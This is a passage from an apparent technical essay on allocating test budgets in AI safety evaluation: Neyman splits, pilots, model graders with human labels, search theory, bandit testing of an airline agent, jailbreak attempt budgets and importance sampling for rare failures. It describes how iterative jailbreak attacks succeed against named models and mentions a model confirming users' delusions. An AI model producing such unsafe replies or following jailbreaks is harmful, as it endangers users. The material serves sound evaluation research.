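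No single split suits both estimates. Using the harm split to estimate the plain failure rate would give a standard error of 0.126 percentage points, almost twice that of the proportional split.

The choice of strata also limits the gain. Sorting conversations into the four contexts and sampling them proportionally lowers the variance by only about 1% compared with drawing 10,000 conversations at random. Similarly, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that differences between subject categories accounted for 7.7% of the variance in scores on *MMLU*, a widely used exam of academic knowledge, while differences between questions within a category accounted for 72.2%. Strata help most when they separate easy tests from hard ones, which subject labels often fail to do.

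### Small pilots that see no failures

The formula depends on the standard deviations, but an evaluator who knew those would already know the failure rates. The obvious remedy is to run a small pilot in every context, estimate each standard deviation from the results, and use the estimates to split the rest of the budget.

Suppose the developer starts with a pilot of 50 conversations in each context. Coding will show no failures 95% of the time, and everyday questions 78% of the time. A context without failures has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so the formula gives it no further tests. This would happen to both coding and everyday questions in about 74% of pilots, leaving 90% of use and almost half of all failures with no tests beyond the pilot. If coding instead showed a single failure, its estimated failure rate would be 2%, 20 times the true rate, and it would get far too many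 tests.

Economists have studied the same problem in experiments that compare a treated group with a control group. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that a split based on a small pilot can be worse than an even one. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, it was worse unless one group's standard deviation was at least 1.43 times the other's. The problem is worse for outcomes with occasional extreme values, such as severity-weighted failures.

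A minimum allocation for each context prevents the worst result, but Yamin (2026) argues in *When and How to Pilot* that any minimum fixed in advance will be too weak after a small pilot or too cautious after a large one. Yamin instead computes a confidence interval for each context's standard deviation and applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints. For a context with 50 passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, so the standard deviation lies between 0 and 0.23. Using the midpoint of about 0.12 instead of zero ensures that the context still receives part of the budget. In simulations of stratified experiments with a pilot of 500, this rule achieved 47% of the possible gain over a split made without a pilot, compared with 31% for the simple pilot method. With a pilot of 30, it did almost no worse than ignoring the pilot, while the simple method lost up to 72%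 in precision in the cases where its average loss was finite.

Yamin also suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) observations for a total budget of n. That would be 464 of the 10,000 conversations, or 116 per context, and the coding pilot would still have no failures 89% of the time. A pilot of reasonable size can identify the contexts that fail often but can't rank the ones that fail this rarely.

A pilot may also use more model calls than it saves. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports a pilot for a set of maths problems that took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation it was meant to improve. The paper concludes that such a pilot is worthwhile only if many evaluations reuse it, and recommends using results from earlier systems where they exist. A developer that tests every new version usually has such results. It is safer to use them to choose the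 split than to predict the new model's failure rate, because a poor split makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Updating the split after every test

An evaluator can revise the split as results arrive instead of fixing it after a pilot. But an evaluator who always follows the latest estimates repeats the mistake of relying on the pilot, because a context that looks free of failures never gets the tests that would correct that impression. Morikawa and colleagues' method, TS-Neyman, avoids this with Thompson sampling, which chooses each test according to a random draw from current beliefs.

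1. Run at least two tests in every stratum, and form a probability distribution for each stratum's variance.
2. Draw one plausible variance at random from each distribution.
3. Calculate how much one more test would reduce the overall variance if the draws were correct, and run the test in the stratum with the largest reduction.
4. Update that stratum's distribution and repeat from step 2.

A stratum with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a large draw and gets another test. As results accumulate, the draws settle near the true variances and the split approaches Neyman's.

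Morikawa and colleagues tried this on five simulated strata with error rates from 2% to 35% and budgets of 100 to 2,000 tests. They compared each method's squared error with that of an "oracle" that used the true variances.

| Method | Squared error relative to the oracle |
|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 |
| Equal split | 1.36 to 1.49 |
| Pilot, then a fixed split | 3.8 to 38 |
| Always following the latest estimates | 4.7 to 79 |

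The ranking was the same on real data, where the task was to estimate how often a text classifier mislabelled online comments. With 2,000 labels, the oracle gave 703 to the 20% of comments the classifier was least confident about. TS-Neyman gave them 695, and the method that followed the latest estimates gave them 1,506. The ratio of the pilot method's error to the oracle's rose from 1.3 to almost 16 as the budget grew, presumably because strata that seemed to need no more tests after the pilot never got any.

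For a developer, an equal split is much safer than trusting a tiny pilot. TS-Neyman's advantage is less certain for safety tests, because the lowest error rate in the simulation was 2%, 20 times the coding failure rate in the running example, and because the method assumes that each result arrives before the next test starts. Morikawa and colleagues also warn that aiming for a precise overall average can leave few tests for small groups, and they recommend a minimum for each stratum.

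### Using a smaller model to find the hard questions

In active testing, evaluators try to choose the most informative tests before paying for any labels. Liu and colleagues do this with a surrogate, a smaller and cheaper model that answers every question in the pool ten times. A question is probably easy if the ten answers agree in meaning, and probably hard if they differ widely. The method puts questions with complete agreement in one stratum and divides the rest into four equal strata by how much the answers vary.

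The surrogate also supplies the missing standard deviations. The method takes the average share of answers that match the most common one, treats it as a success probability p, and gives each stratum tests in proportion to

number of questions × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75)

The added 0.75 prevents a stratum from losing all its tests just because the surrogate was confident. Since √(p(1 − p)) is between 0 and 0.5, the bracket always lies between 0.75 and 1.25. Experts then label the larger model's answers to a random sample from each stratum.

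With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform random sampling, so the typical error was up to about 15% lower. Liu and colleagues also measured how many labels each method needed to reach the same precision.

| Benchmark | Labels with uniform sampling | Labels with active testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic subjects) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
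| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. In a closer analysis of MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of uniform sampling's, and an oracle with the same strata reached only 82.8%. Better guesses about the standard deviations would therefore add almost nothing, and further gains would have to come from better strata. A form of importance sampling that gave each question its own sampling probability and reweighted the results did no better than uniform sampling.

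All four benchmarks have answers that software can check against a key, and none tests safety. The method depends on the same questions being hard for both models. That is plausible for chemistry, but if a small model gives ten similar replies to a person in distress, all ten may be bad. Their similarity would then be weak evidence about whether the larger model fails. Liu and colleagues leave open-ended replies to future work.

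### More prompts or more repeats

Because results vary from run to run, an evaluator has to choose between trying new prompts and repeating old ones. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the variance between prompts, σ_b², from the variance between runs of the same prompt, σ_w². With n prompts and T runs of each, the variance of the average score is

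σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

The budget is the total number of runs, nT. A fixed budget fixes the second term, and only more prompts can reduce the first. The best way to estimate an average is therefore to run as many different prompts as possible once each, and to repeat them only when new ones run out. For example, suppose σ_b² is five times σ_w² and the budget is 400 runs. Running 100 prompts four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 prompts 40 times each, and running 400 prompts once each lowers it by a further 47%.

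Even for an erratic agent, new tasks give a better estimate of average performance than repeated ones, though repeats reveal how inconsistent the agent is. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants, about 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results came from differences between runs of the same task.

New prompts help most when they differ in substance. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* studied maths problems written from templates. Problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74, and with 20 templates, going from five to ten problems per template lowered the standard error by only about 2%. When new questions run out, rewording the existing ones can be more useful than repeating them. In the *MMLU* analysis, running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used new questions first and then new wordings.

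Measuring how reliably a model handles each prompt requires repeated runs. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the number of prompts on which the model's probability of behaving well exceeds a threshold. After r good results in n runs of a prompt, beliefs about the model's success rate on it follow a beta distribution with parameters α + r and β + n − r, where α and β describe the belief before any runs. The method then repeats whichever prompt is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about that number.

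In a single run on 27 GAIA questions, a small GPT-5.4 model answered 17 correctly. Repeated runs showed that its success rate was probably above 90% on only about six of the 27. Using earlier results to choose each prompt took 43% to 44% fewer runs than cycling through the prompts, on GAIA and on a set of simulated household tasks.

The saving disappeared on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. The model refused most requests almost every time, and confirming a rate above 95% takes many runs of each prompt. An evaluator who starts by assuming that all rates are equally likely needs 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure, compared with 13 for a threshold of 80%. At thresholds of 80% or below, Kher and colleagues saved 54% to 84% of the runs. Safety evaluators usually care about high thresholds, where this method helps least. The repeated runs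 still showed, with 90% probability, that the model refused at least one harmful request less than 2% of the time.

Neyman's rule can also divide repeated runs among the tasks in a fixed benchmark when the aim is to estimate the average score. Tasks that the model passes half the time need many more runs than tasks it always passes. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) run a short pilot and pool its results across tasks, so that a task with only passes still has an estimated variance above zero. With 8 to 64 runs per task, this lowered the variance of the estimated score by 12.8% to 33.6% on average compared with running every task equally often. Using the true task variances would have lowered it by about 60%.

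### Cheap graders and a few human labels

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. Human grading is expensive, and *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts it at $5 per judgement, compared with a cent or less for a model. An evaluator can combine the two through prediction-powered inference, which uses a model's verdict on every conversation and human labels on a random sample to correct them:

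estimate = average model verdict + average of (human label − model verdict) in the sample

If the model grader is too strict, the second term is negative and cancels the overestimate on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how bad the grader is, although a bad grader makes it less precise.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculated what share of conversations people should label. For pass-or-fail outcomes, let d be the fraction of conversations on which the grader and the human disagree, V the variance of the human labels, and c_g and c_h the costs of a model verdict and a human label. The best share is

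√[(c_g/c_h) × d/(V − d)]

If a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies, and the model fails in 5% of conversations with people in acute distress, then V is 0.0475 and d is 0.0145. When a model verdict costs a cent and a human label costs $5, humans should label about 3% of the conversations. A grading budget of $1,000 then covers 6,320 model verdicts and 187 human labels, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Spending the whole budget on human labels would buy 200 of them and give a standard error of 1.5 points. Matching the combined method's standard error with human labels alone would cost almost $2,900. These figures exclude the cost of generating the conversations, which for agents can be higher than the cost of grading them.

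The same grader is of little use for estimating the overall failure rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the evaluator should use only human labels if d is larger than about V. For rare failures V is almost equal to the failure rate, so by this rule the grader is worth using only if it disagrees with people less often than the model fails. In the running example the model fails in 0.44% of conversations, and this grader disagrees with people in about 1%. Giving its verdicts less weight can help somewhat, but by the formulas in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), even unlimited verdicts would cut the variance by only about 25%.

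Human labels are most useful where the grader is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend sampling conversations for human review in proportion to the square root of the grader's expected squared error, which is Neyman's rule applied to the grader's mistakes. An evaluator can also choose among several graders. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) planned model verdicts and human labels together and got confidence intervals about 20% narrower than with human labels alone. Using the most accurate grader on every conversation did not always give the most precise result.

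### When the grader's errors outweigh the sampling error

Many evaluators skip the human labels and simply count what the grader flags. False alarms then inflate the count, as they can with messages from people in crisis. The expected result is

flagged rate = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × failure rate

With the same grader and a true failure rate of 0.44%, the flagged rate is 1.39%. The error of 0.95 percentage points is about seven times the sampling margin for 10,000 conversations. Running a million conversations or splitting the tests better wouldn't reduce it.

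*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, an education company that runs 21 model graders on its live product. Once real failures had become rare, a 1% false-positive rate produced enough false alarms to overwhelm the staff who reviewed them. The company had some graders reconsider a failing verdict as part of a panel, and accepted the first passing verdict. It also kept a set of severe failures that the graders must catch, because a grader that rarely raises an alarm might be too lenient.

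An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true failure rate, but small errors in the false-positive rate greatly distort the result. Suppose people check 500 good replies to measure the false-positive rate. The uncertainty in that measurement alone gives the corrected failure rate a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, more than the 0.44% being estimated. Reducing it to the sampling error of a proportional split would take about 29,000 hand-checked replies, so it would be less work to have people grade all 10,000 conversations.

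The true-positive rate matters much less here. At a failure rate of 0.44%, Shen and colleagues' formulas imply that a one-point mistake in the false-positive rate biases the estimate about 226 times as much as a one-point mistake in the true-positive rate. Their method restricts both rates to ranges that the human labels support. On tests of toxic comments and unsafe replies, it lowered squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also divided the replies by the grader's confidence. It can introduce bias if the ranges are wrong.

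Grader error also affects tests of whether a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same equation to convert the limit into a flagged rate. For a limit of 0.1%, the grader in the example would flag 1.09% of replies from a model exactly at the limit and 1.00% from a model that never failed. The evaluator would have to detect this difference of 0.09 percentage points without knowing the grader's 1% false-positive rate exactly.

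*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a grader's mistakes can depend on what an agent does, so an evaluator can't in general apply the error rates measured on one agent to another. The paper recommends having people audit a random sample each time. A developer comparing two versions of a model therefore needs human labels for both, or a change in the grader's mistakes could look like a change in the model.

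## Splitting a budget to find failures

An evaluator looking for faults wants to run each test where it is most likely to reveal one worth repairing. The US Navy had a similar problem in the 1940s, when it had to divide limited search effort among areas of sea that might contain an enemy submarine or a downed pilot. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out how best to divide the effort, and in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953) he observed that the same question constantly arises when someone must divide limited effort between two related tasks.

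### Where the next test is worth most

Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, sets out Koopman's model. A target lies somewhere in one of several regions. Region i has area Aᵢ and contains the target with probability pᵢ. A searcher travels a distance Lᵢ there along a random path and can see a strip of width W. The chance that the target is in that region and the searcher finds it is

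pᵢ × (1 − e^(−WLᵢ/Aᵢ))

Each extra mile in a region adds less to the chance of success than the one before, because the path increasingly crosses water already covered. The best plan is to search the next mile wherever it adds most. By the end, one more mile would add the same amount in every region searched. The searcher skips regions where even the first mile would add less than that.

Tests can take the place of miles. Suppose a context contains a fault with probability q, the fault appears in a fraction r of uses, and missing it costs M. After n tests, one more is worth

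q × M × r × (1 − r)ⁿ

because the fault has to exist, escape the first n tests and appear in the next one. The developer should keep testing until this value falls to the price of a test.

For example, suppose q is 10%, M is 1,000,000, a test costs 10, and the developer can repair any fault it finds at no extra cost.

| Share of uses in which the fault appears | Value of the first test | Best number of tests | Chance that those tests miss the fault, if it exists |
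|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 66 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | about 460 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 2,300 | 10% |
| 0.027% | 27 | about 3,680 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0 | 100% |

As a fault gets rarer, the best number of tests first rises, because the fault takes more tests to catch. But each test also becomes less likely to catch it, so the number peaks at about 3,680 and then falls to zero, even though the fault would do just as much damage. At a fault rate of 0.01%, the first test has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a loss of 1,000,000, so its expected benefit equals its cost, and every later test is worth less.

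A developer worried about such a rare fault should look for a cheaper test or use a method such as red teaming that can make the fault appear more often. If an expert wrote prompts that triggered the fault 1% of the time, running about 460 tests would again be worthwhile.

The table uses the same damage figure for a missed fault however rarely the fault appears, which suits a fault that would be catastrophic even if it happened only once. Most faults do less damage if they appear less often. If the damage fell in proportion to the fault's frequency, from 1,000,000 at 1% to 100,000 at 0.1%, the first test for the rarer fault would be worth only 10, and the best number of tests would already be zero.

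Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 tests across three contexts, each of which might contain a fault, again with a probability of 10% and a cost of 1,000,000. The faults would appear in 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of uses, respectively. The first 229 tests should go to the first context, where each is worth more than any test elsewhere. The developer should then divide the remaining tests between the first two contexts, ending with 299 in the first and 701 in the second. The third context would get its first test only after the other two had received a combined total of about 2,760.

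The developer can follow this plan without knowing its final budget. Koopman noticed, as Engler describes, that the best plan for a whole search is the best plan for its first part followed by the best plan for the rest, given that the first part found nothing. A team that gets another 1,000 tests can therefore continue where it stopped, without having wasted any of the first 1,000.

The plan can fail if the guesses behind it are wrong. A developer that expected the fault to appear in 1% of uses would stop after about 460 tests. If the true figure were 0.1%, those tests would have a 63% chance of missing it.

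The formula also assumes that returns diminish at a particular rate. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (De Guenin, 1961) extended Koopman's theory to searches where the chance of detection follows some other curve. Engler gives prospecting for oil as an example. AI tests also need a different curve, because later prompts from one template add less than the formula predicts. The developer should therefore move on to a new template sooner.

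### Proportional splits never do worse than random testing

Software researchers have also studied how to test without guessing where the faults are. In partition testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into groups and tests some from each. Ideally, all the inputs in a group either succeed or fail together (*PSALM*, 2025), so one test per group would be enough.

Real groups are rarely so uniform, and early experiments were discouraging. *STADS* (2018) recounts that Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing, which takes at least one input from every group, and found that partition testing did only slightly better. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments with different settings and concluded that "partition testing does not inspire confidence".

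Weyuker and Jeng showed in 1991 that partition testing can be more or less likely than random testing to find at least one failure, depending on how the failures are distributed across the groups. Chen and Yu then proved that it is never less likely to do so if each group gets tests in proportion to its size, no matter how the tester chooses the groups.

The proof is short. Let context i have share of use wᵢ and failure rate pᵢ. The chance that n tests all pass is

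random testing: (Σ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ))ⁿ

proportional split: (Π (1 − pᵢ)^wᵢ)ⁿ

The first bracket is the ordinary weighted average of the pass rates, and the second is their weighted geometric average. A geometric average is never larger than the ordinary one, so a proportional split is never more likely to miss every failure.

Other splits have no such guarantee. Suppose a model is used in two contexts, and its only fault is in the one that gets 90% of the use, where it appears in 1% of cases. With 100 tests, a proportional split puts 90 in that context and finds the fault with probability 60%, while an equal split puts 50 there and finds it with probability 39%. Random testing does almost as well as the proportional split, trailing it by only about 0.02 percentage points, which is consistent with what Duran and Ntafos saw.

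A proportional split never does worse than random testing, but it can do much worse than an equal split. If the same fault were in the context with only 10% of use, the proportional split would give that context 10 tests and find the fault with probability 10%, while the equal split would still find it with probability 39%. The running example is similar, because its smaller contexts have higher failure rates. With 100 tests, random testing and a proportional split would each find at least one failure about 36% of the time, while an equal split of 25 tests per context would do so 86% of the time.

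A developer with no idea where its model fails can therefore use a proportional split, but one that has evidence, such as the studies of crisis and relationship conversations, loses a lot by ignoring it. The guarantee also covers only the first failure and treats all failures as equally bad, so it helps little if the developer already has a list of failures and wants to find the serious ones.

### Learning from each result

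Evidence also builds up during testing, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's study of an airline-booking agent shows how an evaluator can use it. Choosing which scenario to run next is what statisticians call a bandit problem, after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury point to a precedent in software security, where programs that test other software by feeding it odd inputs have used bandit methods to decide which inputs to vary next.

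The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, handled 70 scenarios such as cancelling a booking or changing a flight. Another copy of GPT-4o played the customer. Each scenario has a fixed impact score:

- 5 if it involves an irreversible action
- 4 if it changes a booking and requires payment or confirmation
- 3 if it makes any other change
- 1 if it only looks something up

Thompson sampling here draws a plausible failure rate for each scenario, whereas TS-Neyman draws a plausible variance for each stratum. Thompson sampling then multiplies each rate by the scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest result. After f failures and s successes, it draws a scenario's rate from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + f and 1 + s, so for an untried scenario every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

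Suppose a cancellation with a score of 5 has failed in one of four trials, a lookup with a score of 1 has failed in all three of its trials, and a paid upgrade with a score of 4 has never been tried. Their results average 1.7, 0.8 and 2.0. The upgrade has a good chance of being tested next because it is important and untested. The cancellation will still be chosen when its draw is high and the upgrade's is low. The lookup is seldom chosen, even though it has failed every time, because its score is low.

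A second version also uses the features of a scenario, such as whether it involves a payment. After every trial, a statistical model predicts how often each scenario will fail, including those the evaluator hasn't tried. Each prediction counts as much as two extra trials of the scenario.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested the rules by replaying 824 recorded trials, with 6 to 17 trials per scenario. Each time a rule selected a scenario, they drew one of that scenario's unused results. They ran the replay 30 times with the results in different orders and compared each rule with an oracle that had advance access to every result.

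| Share of the oracle's impact-weighted failures found | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 25% | 26% | 37% | 81% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 67% | 76% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Highest impact score × observed failure rate | 82% | 81% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | 78% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86% | 80% | 90% | 99.7% |

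At 50 trials, a much simpler rule than Thompson sampling closed most of the gap between 25% and 86%, reaching 82%. The rule multiplies the impact score by the observed failure rate and picks a random scenario a tenth of the time. Scenario features helped only at 50 and 100 trials, when most scenarios had few results of their own. Thompson sampling's way of exploring clearly helped at 300 and 500 trials. A developer with a small budget could use the simple rule and lose little.

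The even split catches up at 700 trials partly because the trials are replayed from recorded results. By then every rule has used 85% of those results, and the adaptive rules have no failures left to find and must spend their remaining trials on scenarios that always pass. In live testing, a scenario can be run any number of times, so an adaptive rule could keep returning to the same few failures until the budget ran out.

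It is unclear how far the result applies to safety testing. The study covers one airline, and its figures imply that the agent failed in about 42% of trials, so even a few trials gave the rules a lot of information. In the running example, 50 conversations drawn at random from real use would contain no failures 80% of the time. An adaptive rule would then have almost no information except the severity scores, and would need far more tests to outperform a sensible fixed split.

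The impact scores are another weak point. If a scenario's score is set too low, a rule that multiplies by impact will rarely test it, so the rule is unlikely to collect evidence of the mistake. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge this, and note that their fixed scores cannot reflect the severity of a new kind of failure.

### Repeats of the same fault

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's measure counts every failed trial, even if the same scenario has already failed in the same way. With about twelve recorded trials per scenario, a rule could spend all 50 trials on five scenarios and still score close to the maximum. They caution that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more diverse ones.

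A developer who allocates tests by counting failures can choose the wrong context. In the running example, the model fails in 5% of conversations with people in acute distress and 2% of conversations about health advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distress failures come from one fault that appears in 4% of conversations and ten others that each appear in 0.1%, while the health advice failures come from twenty faults that each appear in 0.1%. The developer has run 500 tests in each context and has budget for 500 more in one of them.

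| Context | Failures in the first 500 tests | Different faults found | Further failures from 500 more tests | New faults from 500 more tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in acute distress | 25 | 4.9 | 25 | 2.4 |
| Health and personal advice | 10 | 7.9 | 10 | 4.8 |

The next 500 tests should go to health, where they would uncover new faults that do about 43 units of harm per 10,000 real conversations, compared with about 24 in distress. Each rare fault does nearly as much harm in health (9 units) as in distress (10), because far more people ask for health advice. Multiplying failures by severity would instead favor a test in distress by a factor of 25, but most of the further failures there would come from the fault the developer already knows about.

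A developer can remove the repeats by repairing the common fault before testing further. When a repair would take too long, reviewers can group failures by cause and give credit only for the first in each group. The grouping takes judgement, because whether two replies look alike doesn't reliably show whether they have the same cause. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury expect scenarios governed by the same airline policy to fail in similar ways, but their method doesn't group failures and treats each scenario as unrelated to the others.

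Counting only new faults also changes when testing should end. The evaluator finds new faults in a context less often as fewer remain, so the decision to stop depends on how many are still undiscovered.

### How long to pursue one attack

In a multi-turn attack, a person or an attacker model tries to get a harmful reply over several messages, rephrasing when the target model refuses. Evaluators have to divide the budget first among the harmful requests and then between starting new attempts and continuing old ones.

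An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 64% chance in fifty, even though the model and its weakness are the same. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that published success rates don't show this difference in effort. One well-known attack refines its prompt over 500 steps, while another rewrites the request once. The paper proposes a success rate that is explicitly discounted for the number of steps.

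More turns and retries also let an attacker recover from a refusal or abandon an unproductive conversation. *MT-JailBench* (2026) limited each multi-turn attack it compared to three retries per turn, ten interactions in total and no restarts. Some attacks depended substantially more on a larger budget than others, so a ranking made without a common limit may partly reflect how long each attack was allowed to search.

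For finding failures, many short attempts may be better than a few long ones. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated attack that refines its prompts succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at the first step. Against the newer Fable 5.1, 364 of 670 successes came at the first step. By the third step, new successes had fallen sharply. Koopman's model predicts this decline, because the easiest requests succeed early and those that remain are harder. At some point, a first attempt on a new request is therefore worth more than another attempt on an old one.

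That finding concerns deliberate attacks, so it shouldn't set the length of every test. A developer that stopped every conversation after three turns would miss the delusions that Sharma and colleagues saw Claude confirm over long conversations. The choice of attacker also matters, and forecasts of rare failures can help an evaluator choose an attacker.

Evaluators may also want to know how many attempts a failure usually takes. This is hard to measure when runs stop before a failure occurs. If a request has produced nothing harmful after ten attempts, the first harmful response might have come on the eleventh attempt or the ten-thousandth. Medical researchers have the same difficulty measuring survival time when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

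Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) borrowed the medical methods in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. They measure how many times a model answers a prompt before it gives an unsafe reply, and predict a lower bound on that number for new prompts. With a 90% target, the model should give at least the predicted number of safe replies before an unsafe one for about 90% of prompts. Their example of a harmless prompt that could eventually get an unsafe reply is a request for a joke that would make someone's grandfather laugh.

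Their method can give some prompts more attempts than others, but the evaluator has to set each prompt's limit before seeing any replies. If the evaluator instead gave up on a prompt whenever the model refused firmly, the runs that ended early would mostly be those in which an unsafe reply was still many attempts away. Treating those runs as typical would make the model look less safe than it is. Extending runs that looked worrying would cause similar distortions.

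*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) covers multi-turn attacks and budgets that change during testing. A November follow-up, *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026), handles tasks that arrive one after another. For each task, the method predicts an upper limit on the number of interactions the agent will need. It then either runs the task up to that limit, with a chosen probability, or skips it. If the average budget is 25 interactions per task and a task has a predicted limit of 50, the evaluator can run it with probability one half. Any unused budget carries over to later tasks.

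Because the evaluator knows these probabilities, it can correct for the tasks it skipped. If a task had a 25% chance of running and the agent exceeded the predicted limit, that result counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar tasks that the evaluator probably skipped. The method also fills in a predicted result for each skipped task and adjusts the results of the tasks that ran so that the predictions cancel out on average. Good predictions make the estimate more precise, and it stays unbiased even when they are poor.

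In tests on software repair, medical search and instruction following, the limits held for close to the intended 90% of tasks. A simpler method that used only the reweighting set its limits needlessly high. These experiments measured how soon agents succeeded, but Maor Lotan and colleagues say the same approach could measure how soon agents do something unsafe. The guarantee applies to the average over all tasks, so the limits could be badly wrong for a small group of users. It also depends on the grader making no mistakes.

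### Why the failures found are not a failure rate

Tests chosen by an adaptive rule overstate the failure rate, as do the tasks that Asgari and colleagues picked for their difficulty. In the airline study, Thompson sampling with scenario features found about 44 failures in 50 trials, or 88%, while the true average was about 42%.

Averaging the rates measured for each scenario can mislead in the opposite direction, by giving too low a figure. Suppose every scenario fails 20% of the time. An evaluator runs each one once, drops those that pass, and runs the others nine more times. Four-fifths of the scenarios end with a measured rate of zero. In the remaining fifth, the first trial fails and so do about 1.8 of the next nine, for a measured rate of 28%. The average over all scenarios is 5.6%, well below the true 20%, because an early pass is partly luck and a dropped scenario gets no later trials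 to correct its measured rate of zero.

Reweighting can remove these biases if the evaluator records how likely each test was to be chosen. It works only if every scenario always has some chance of selection, because no weight can correct for scenarios that could never be tested. Very small chances are also a problem, because a failure in a scenario that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being tested counts a thousand times and can outweigh everything else in the estimate. Maor Lotan and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for every task they evaluate.

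A simpler solution is to keep two sets of results. In the running example, the developer could draw 2,000 of its 10,000 conversations at random from real use and use an adaptive rule to choose the other 8,000. The random sample would estimate the overall failure rate of 0.44% to within about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.13 if all 10,000 were random. The developer would use the adaptive tests to find faults to repair and leave their results out of the failure rate estimate.

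## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A random sample can measure a failure rate only if it contains some failures. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of including it. An evaluator can make such failures more common in testing and correct the estimate for this afterwards, or measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate.

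### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of conversation x in real use, and let f(x) be 1 if the model fails in it and 0 otherwise. Importance sampling draws tests from a different distribution, the proposal, in which x has probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The second sum is an average over tests drawn from the proposal, in which each failure is multiplied by the test's weight, p(x)/q(x). If the proposal produces a conversation 1,000 times as often as real users do, a failure in that conversation counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal has some chance of producing every conversation in which the model could fail.

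Importance sampling can require far fewer tests than plain random sampling. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) shows that the relative error of plain random sampling is about 1/√(n × failure rate), where n is the number of tests. Reducing that error to 10% takes 100/(failure rate) tests, which is 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure. Suppose the evaluator instead has an ideal proposal that makes the model fail 10% of the time and oversamples every failure by the same factor of 100,000. The relative error is then √(0.9/(0.1 × n)), or 3/√n, so 900 tests are enough. About 90 of them fail, each failure has a weight of 0.00001, and the estimate is 90 × 0.00001 / 900, or one in a million.

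In practice, proposals oversample some failures more than others, and the resulting uneven weights waste tests. Owen estimates how often a software project of ten tasks, which takes about 18 days on average, would take more than 70. When he made all ten tasks four times as slow, one of 10,000 simulations carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole set was only as informative as about five equally weighted simulations. Slowing only the four tasks that mainly determine the finish date gave about 1,200 times less variance than plain sampling. A proposal should therefore change what causes the failure and leave the rest of the conversation as it is in real use.

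### A failure that the proposal misses

Suppose the model also has a second fault, as common as the first, so that the true failure rate is two in a million. The evaluator built the proposal around the first fault, and tests drawn from it trigger the second only once in a billion. In 900 tests the evaluator will almost certainly see about 90 failures of the first kind and none of the second. The evaluator will then report a rate of one in a million, half the true rate, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. Running more tests from the same proposal would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

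The estimate is still unbiased in the mathematical sense. About once in a million repetitions of the experiment, the second fault would appear with a weight of 1,000, and the estimated failure rate would be above 100%. These results raise the average estimate to two in a million, but they don't help someone who runs the experiment once.

Owen shows the same error in a method that improves its proposal automatically. The rare event could happen in two equally likely ways. The method moved its proposal towards one of them and gave an estimate of about half the true probability.

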